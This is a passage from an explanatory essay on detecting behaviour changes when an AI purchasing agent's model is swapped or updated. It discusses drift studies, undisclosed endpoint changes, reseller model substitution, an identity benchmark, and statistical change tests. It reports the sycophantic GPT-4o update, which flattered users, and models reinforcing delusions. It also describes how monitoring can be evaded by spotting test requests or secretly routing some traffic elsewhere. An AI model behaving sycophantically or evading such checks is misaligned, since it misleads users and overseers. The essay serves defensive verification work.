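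Other customers' experience could shorten the wait. If a trade association tracked 40 purchasing agents that moved from Model A to Model B and found that two changed markedly, the same calculation would put e at 3/45, or about 0.07. Those agents have different prompts and tools, so this is weaker evidence than the purchasing agent's own history, but the supplier would have it on the day of the swap, and it is harder for the wholesaler to skew in its own favour.

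The wholesaler can also limit the supplier's potential losses while e is uncertain by having Model B place small orders at first. In the calculation above, 50 clean orders of €200 lower the estimate as much as 50 of €2,000, with a tenth of the money at risk. The supplier should still be cautious about the first large order, because a model that handles small orders well may handle a large one differently.

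## How much does behaviour change behind an unchanged name?

The 20% chance that a new model would change the purchasing agent's behaviour was invented. Measuring the real probability would require following many trading agents through their updates. So far, researchers have taken the easier approach of sending the same questions to the same model name at different times and comparing the answers.

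### Updates under one model name

The best-known early comparison, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight kinds of task in March and June 2023. Scores changed considerably, sometimes downwards, and GPT-4 became worse at following instructions. The paper also measured how often one version disagreed with itself on a repeated question, a baseline that any study of drift needs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the paper's two figures as 2.8% and 7.0%.

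In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o changed the model's behaviour but not its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April and was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

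OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It suspects that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, caused the problem together. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI published no figure for the size of the shift. The wholesaler could make the same mistake with Model B, since the first people to try it will be the wholesaler's own buyers, who may well like an agent that squeezes suppliers.

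*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) later measured the size of one such change, in gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that OpenAI can point at a newer version at any time. The study used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. Another model played the user for 20 turns, and graders scored each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion. The study ran these conversations in early October 2025 and compared the results with another team's run of the same prompts in mid-August. Bad behaviours outweighed good ones by roughly ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

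Fourteen conversations on each date is a small sample, and the two teams may have worked slightly differently. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both runs, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the reversal. The change was an improvement, but a counterparty that had tested the model in August would still have been badly wrong about it in October.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that what OpenAI presents as the same model behaved very differently on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the interface that other programs use. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. A trade association that tested the purchasing agent's model through one service might therefore certify behaviour that suppliers never see through another.

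Studies that report little or no drift are hard to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument* reviews several and finds that none states its resolution, the smallest change it could reliably distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Changes that providers don't announce

Developers who want stability usually choose the name of a fixed version. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked how stable such services are by monitoring 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models, at ten companies for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token, or word fragment, in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to its most likely answers. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so they averaged them over 24 requests at a time and flagged a change only when the gap between neighbouring averages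 was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

The method flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that many companies can host them. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details about suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method flags new hardware or software as readily as new weights, and one of the 37 changes probably affected only how the provider turned the model's output into text. A trading partner would probably notice far fewer changes.

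Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 mostly cheap endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog. On 29 January it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who missed the notice would have kept sending the old name but received the new model's answers. Chauvin and colleagues also cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

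Some providers serve a model that behaves differently from the developer's release from the start. In summer 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with the weights Meta had released. Eleven produced measurably different output, and some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been. A provider may have compressed the weights to save money, added a watermark or misconfigured the model, but the comparison can't show which.

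The worst results come from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at each of three "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. A fingerprint test, which compares answers to set questions with those of known models, matched a different model from the one advertised in 11 of the 24 cases. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of substitution rather than proof, and they don't extend it to the 14 other resellers they identified. An operator that rents directly from OpenAI or Google runs much less risk, but the supplier can't see where the wholesaler rents its model.

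Even a version list that correctly names Model B doesn't show how well the agent will work. The fingerprint test correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the eight models, at all three resellers. Yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was 83.82% on Google's own service and about 37% at the resellers, for reasons that Zhang and colleagues could not establish.

### Reciting an identity and acting on it

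An updated agent may still state who it is but act differently. *Identity Is More Than Recall* presents PAI-Bench, a benchmark that measures what an agent can state about its identity separately from how it acts. Each test agent gets an identity document with its name, lineage, mission, values in order of priority, working habits and the rules for changing the document. The lineage includes a "direct parent", the identity immediately before the agent's own.

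The researchers installed the benchmark's 16 invented profiles on three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. Each of the 48 installations answered the same 32 probes in fresh conversations, for a total of 1,536 responses. The agents could not read the scoring rules, which were kept in a separate program.

Some probes asked for a single fact. Another, phrased in everyday words, asked the agent to describe itself in four sentences, covering who it was, where it came from, what it was for and what it called its collaborator.

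| Fact in the identity document | Correct when asked directly | Present in the self-portrait |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's name | 48 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
| Its direct parent | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| How it addresses its collaborator | 48 of 48 | 42 of 48 |

The agents had access to the missing facts, but the wording of the question affected which ones they used. A follow-up with eight profiles on Luna replaced "where you come from" and similar phrases with the exact field names. All three facts then appeared in 7 of 8 portraits, up from none. Another follow-up changed only the label for the agent's software in its startup text. The agent's own name appeared in 7 of 8 portraits instead of 1, but the parent was still missing from all of them.

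If the supplier asks the purchasing agent which version came before it, the agent will probably answer correctly, because the wholesaler carried the file over. But a correct answer is not evidence that Model B follows the values in the same file.

The behaviour probes are more relevant to order 201. In them, the agent must choose between lawful and equally feasible actions according to its declared values and habits. On the first eight profiles, Sol scored 79.7%, Terra 56.8% and Luna 56.2%. A real agent moved from Sol to Terra could keep its name and identity document but act on its stated values less reliably.

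PAI-Bench can't confirm this, because it compares separate installations and never follows one agent through an update. It also took only one answer per condition, so chance may explain part of the gap. The grading adds uncertainty too, because Claude Opus 5 scored the same answers 12.5 points lower on average than GPT-6 Astra, which produced these scores. The two graders gave identical marks on only 48.3% of answers. PAI-Bench proposes the missing experiment of running the same profile and probes before and after a move. The Codex-to-Claude move described earlier showed only that a working agent's records survived.

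### Fifteen good versions, then a bad one

An honest-looking history of updates can also mislead. The package postmark-mcp let AI agents send email through Postmark, a company that delivers email for other firms' software. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, which an impersonator published on npm. He copied the code from a genuine project on GitHub, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*.

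Koi Security, the firm that exposed the theft, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked perfectly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code, which sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports just over 1,643 total downloads before npm removed the package. Nobody has published a reliable count of stolen emails.

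The package kept its name and publisher, so anyone who checked only those would have accepted the harmful version. By the earlier arithmetic, 15 harmless updates would have lowered the estimated chance of a change from 20% to 5% just before the harmful one. That calculation treats a bad update as an accident, but an attacker can wait until people trust the package before releasing one.

Comparing the tool's visible results would probably have missed the change too, because the emails still went out as requested. The new line was in the code, so a hash of the tool's description would have changed only if the publisher had also rewritten the description. A user could have caught the change by comparing the code of the two versions, or by sending test emails through a server that records every recipient.

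### Comparing answers before and after

A counterparty without access to the weights can still test whether the output has changed. Gao and colleagues designed their test for rented models:

1. Before the update, choose 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each, with a limit of 50 tokens per answer.
2. After the update, collect the same number of answers to the same prompts, with the same settings.
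3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token. Do this for every pair.
4. Average the counts for pairs of old answers, for pairs of new answers, and for pairs with one of each.
5. Leaving out a scaling factor, calculate D = (old with old) + (new with new) − 2 × (old with new).
6. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and calculate D again. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one, conclude that the model has changed.

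Suppose two old answers agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also agree at 20, and an old and a new answer agree at 14. Then D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about 20 and D would be close to zero.

With a 5% cut-off, the test raises a false alarm for about one unchanged model in twenty. In simulations, it detected a median of 77.4% of cases where Gao and colleagues had compressed the weights or added a watermark, but it was much weaker against the mildest compression. It caught every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some members of the Llama family. Zhang and colleagues checked the test on six endpoints of their own, three that served the stated model and three that served a substitute, and measured 4.67% false alarms and 18.67% misses. Their fingerprint test did better, with 3%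 false alarms and 5% misses, but it needs a reference set that includes the substitute.

The supplier has to collect its comparison answers before the update, because it can't get them afterwards. It also deals with an agent rather than a bare model, and *AgentProv* (2026) shows that text-based tests can wrongly indicate a model swap when only the system prompt differs. AgentProv instead compares which tools a model chooses in set situations, and it detected the difference in all 630 pairs of model versions it tried. Similarly, the supplier should ignore the wording of the agent's messages and compare its decisions, such as the quantities it orders and the prices it accepts.

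Honest services also vary in how they run the same model, so *API-TAIL* (2026) requires a test to wrongly accuse any honest endpoint at most 10% of the time. That rate is still too high for a routine check, because a supplier that tested 40 customers' agents each month could wrongly suspect about four of them every time.

A more sensitive test isn't necessarily more useful to the supplier, who would get alarms about changes that never affect an order. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first words for its answer, because a tiny change in the weights will then shift which word it favours. With five such prompts and three answers to each, their method gave changed models a higher score than unchanged ones about 90% of the time. It can often detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year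 at GPT-4.1 prices. The method needs direct access to the model, so it suits a wholesaler that wants to know when its provider has changed something.

If the wholesaler has announced the swap, the supplier still wants to know how the agent's behaviour has changed. With the wholesaler's agreement, it could test the agent on the same 20 situations before and after each update, including an 8% price rise, a short delivery and a duplicate invoice, and record what the agent does. These tests would quickly reveal a change in bargaining like the one between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7.

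Test tasks need to include hard cases. At one reseller, Qwen2.5-7B seems to have replaced GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues found that the two models scored almost the same on difficult science questions, 42.93% and 44.61%, but 3.33% and 14.44% on competition mathematics. Similarly, two models might handle routine orders equally well and a disputed invoice very differently.

### Rare failures

Neither kind of test works well for rare behaviour. If a failure occurs independently with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

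| How often the failure occurs | Seen in 50 trials | Seen in 250 trials | Seen in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 92% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 92% | almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 22% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 26% |

Gao and colleagues' test uses 250 new answers, so it would usually include no one-in-a-thousand failures. Even if one appeared, it would hardly change the average. The supplier would need about 3,000 orders to be 95% sure of seeing such a failure, which would take more than 14 years at four orders a week.

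A provider can exploit this weakness. *API-TAIL* describes an endpoint that sends only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. If the share is 2%, about 5 of 250 test answers come from the substitute.

Some failures occur only under specific conditions, and trials that don't include those conditions won't reveal them. If Model B mishandles only orders above €15,000, a test made up of €500 orders will miss the problem. The operator may also recognise the test. Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider could identify monitoring requests and give consistent answers only to those. For example, a dishonest wholesaler could send anything that looks like a test to Model A. The supplier can make tests harder to recognise by varying the tasks and mixing them with ordinary correspondence.

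### Limits after an update

Because affordable tests miss rare failures, the supplier should also limit how much one can cost. A simple rule is to keep the expected loss per order at its level before the update. With the earlier figures, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.45% to 1.36% after the swap. As the rate has tripled, the largest order the supplier will ship on credit falls to a third, from €18,000 to €6,000, and then rises as clean orders accumulate:

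| Clean orders since the update | Estimated failure rate | Largest order on credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36% | €6,000 |
| 10 | 0.86% | €9,500 |
| 25 | 0.60% | €13,600 |
| 50 | 0.45% | €18,000 |

An order counts as clean only when the payment arrives. At four orders a week on thirty days' credit, the supplier would reach the second row after about seven weeks and the last row after about four months. By then the agent could have 17 unpaid orders of €6,000 each, or €102,000, so the supplier should also reduce the total balance it allows.

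Applying the full schedule to every update would be a mistake, because an agent that changed something every three months would never get its old limit back, and the wholesaler would have a reason to stop reporting changes. The supplier could apply the full schedule only when there is a new model, a new operator or a failed test, and check only the next few orders after a prompt edit.

The wholesaler can soften the effect by introducing Model B gradually. After its failed update, OpenAI plans a similar optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try some new versions before everyone else. If every order includes the version number of the agent that placed it, the supplier can limit version 3 to €6,000 and keep shipping version 2's orders on the old terms. If Model B does badly, the wholesaler can return to version 2, as OpenAI returned to the earlier GPT-4o. The supplier can then restore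 the old limit once it has checked that Model B left nothing harmful in the agent's memory.

These limits don't help if the supplier never learns of the update, or if the operator waits for them to end before cheating, as the publisher of postmark-mcp waited through 15 versions. The supplier therefore also needs to cap the unpaid balance at an amount it can afford to lose, however long the agent's record.
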